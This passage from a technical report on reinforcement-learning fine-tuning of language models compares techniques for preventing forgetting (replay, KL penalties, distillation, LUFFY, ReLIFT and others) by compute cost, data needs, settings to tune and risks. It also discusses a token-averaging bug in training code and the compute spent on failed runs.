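Replay data is easy to obtain if the developer still has the original training set, as OpenAI did. For a model whose training set is closed, someone has to build a substitute. Ding and Wang's regenerated set used 900,000 answers from three large models, though their simpler version with one unfiltered answer per instruction preserved mathematical ability almost as well. With that simpler method, generating 4 million replay tokens takes 8 million × $N$ operations, a third of the compute needed to train on them once. Choosing prompts that cover the skills at risk is harder than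 generating the answers.

Old data can also bring back behaviour the developer wanted to remove. In InstructGPT, replaying web text undid much of the gain in truthfulness on one version of TruthfulQA. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering the pretraining text used for replay as one way to reduce harmful outputs. Answers regenerated from an earlier model need similar checks because they also preserve that model's faults.

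### Tuning the mixture

Testing a setting can take far more compute than using it. In the example, a GRPO run with replay takes 19% more compute than one without, but five full runs with different replay weights take almost six times as much as a single plain run. OpenAI limited the compute used for tuning by choosing the weight on its smallest model, where each replay update takes less than 1% of the operations needed for the largest. Shorter test runs also save compute, but they are riskier because forgetting may appear only later in training, as it did when OpenAI doubled the length of training.

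The weight interacts with other settings. OpenAI also varied the KL weight, the share of pretraining text in the initial SFT stage and the number of SFT epochs. LUFFY has another setting to tune, the constant in its shaping function, and Setlur and colleagues tried three values of it when they used LUFFY as a baseline.

Plain SFT needs tuning too. Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the SFT settings from the SRFT paper, which had a lower learning rate, a larger batch and a different schedule than LUFFY's. The model's average score was 48.3, compared with 53.8 using LUFFY's settings. With the better baseline, SRFT's lead over SFT alone on the same benchmarks shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. For a developer with a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to tune SFT before trying a more complicated method.

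Compute estimates should also include failed runs. The main reinforcement stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 GPU-hours in successful runs and another 775 in failed attempts. Continued pretraining, SFT and preference training together used 327 GPU-hours.

### Running two kinds of data in one program

A combined update needs two data streams and a loss that weights them correctly. OpenAI's method computes the two gradients separately, which keeps the losses apart. Code that averages over tokens is more error-prone. Limozin and colleagues corrected the token-averaging fault described earlier, which they found in LUFFY's reinforcement code and in both parts of ReLIFT. They trace it to pretraining software, where the fault has no effect because every batch contains the same number of tokens. Demonstrations and rollouts vary in length, so the fault affects almost every step when training on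 them.

Even a correct average can change the data mixture during training, with no change to the settings. If a program averages the loss over 16 million rollout tokens and 4 million replay tokens together, replay makes up 20% of the tokens at first, but its share falls to 11% if the rollouts double in length. In the Zurich experiments, responses shortened from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 during reinforcement learning after SFT, while those from the mixed methods grew longer. Averaging the loss separately for each data stream avoids the problem.

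### Costs and risks by technique

The compute figures below are relative to the GRPO step of 128 million × $N$ operations. They exclude tuning and obtaining data unless stated otherwise.

| Technique | Extra compute | Data needed | Settings to tune | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay loss | 19% for 4 million tokens; about 600% at OpenAI's ratio | Text or answers that use the old skills | Replay weight and amount of data | Lower reward; old faults return |
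| KL penalty | 25% | None | KL weight and reference model | Skills missing from the training prompts still fade |
| Instruction prompts with a verifier | In proportion to the prompts added | Prompts with checkable constraints | Share of prompts; reward for each constraint | Responses satisfy the checker but neglect the request |
| Distillation from an earlier model | 16% for 1,000 prompts with one response each | Prompts for the old skills | Choice of teacher; number of steps | New skills fade if the prompts overlap with them |
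| Weight averaging | Almost none | None, apart from tests | Averaging weight | Part of the new skill is lost |
| Demonstration in the rollout group (LUFFY) | 7% with a 4,200-token demonstration | A correct solution to each problem | Shaping constant | The model copies the expert's style |
| SFT on failed problems (ReLIFT) | About 2% of the total in the published run | Solutions to the problems the model fails | When to switch; SFT learning rate | SFT overwrites what reinforcement taught |
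| SFT before reinforcement | 59% for three passes over 1,000 demonstrations of 4,200 tokens | A large set of correct solutions | Learning rate, epochs and stopping point | Severe forgetting during SFT |
| Partial solutions (PrefixRL) | Sampling until a correct solution appears | One correct solution to each hard problem | Where to cut the solutions | The opening may already break an instruction |
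| Rejection sampling instead of GRPO | 66% less with 8 samples; 9% more with 32 | Prompts and a verifier or reward model | Samples per prompt, threshold and rounds | Less variety; errors in the reward grow |
| Dynamic sampling | 25% if a batch needs twice as many prompts | A larger pool of prompts | Group size and limits on difficulty | Mastered prompts stop protecting old skills |
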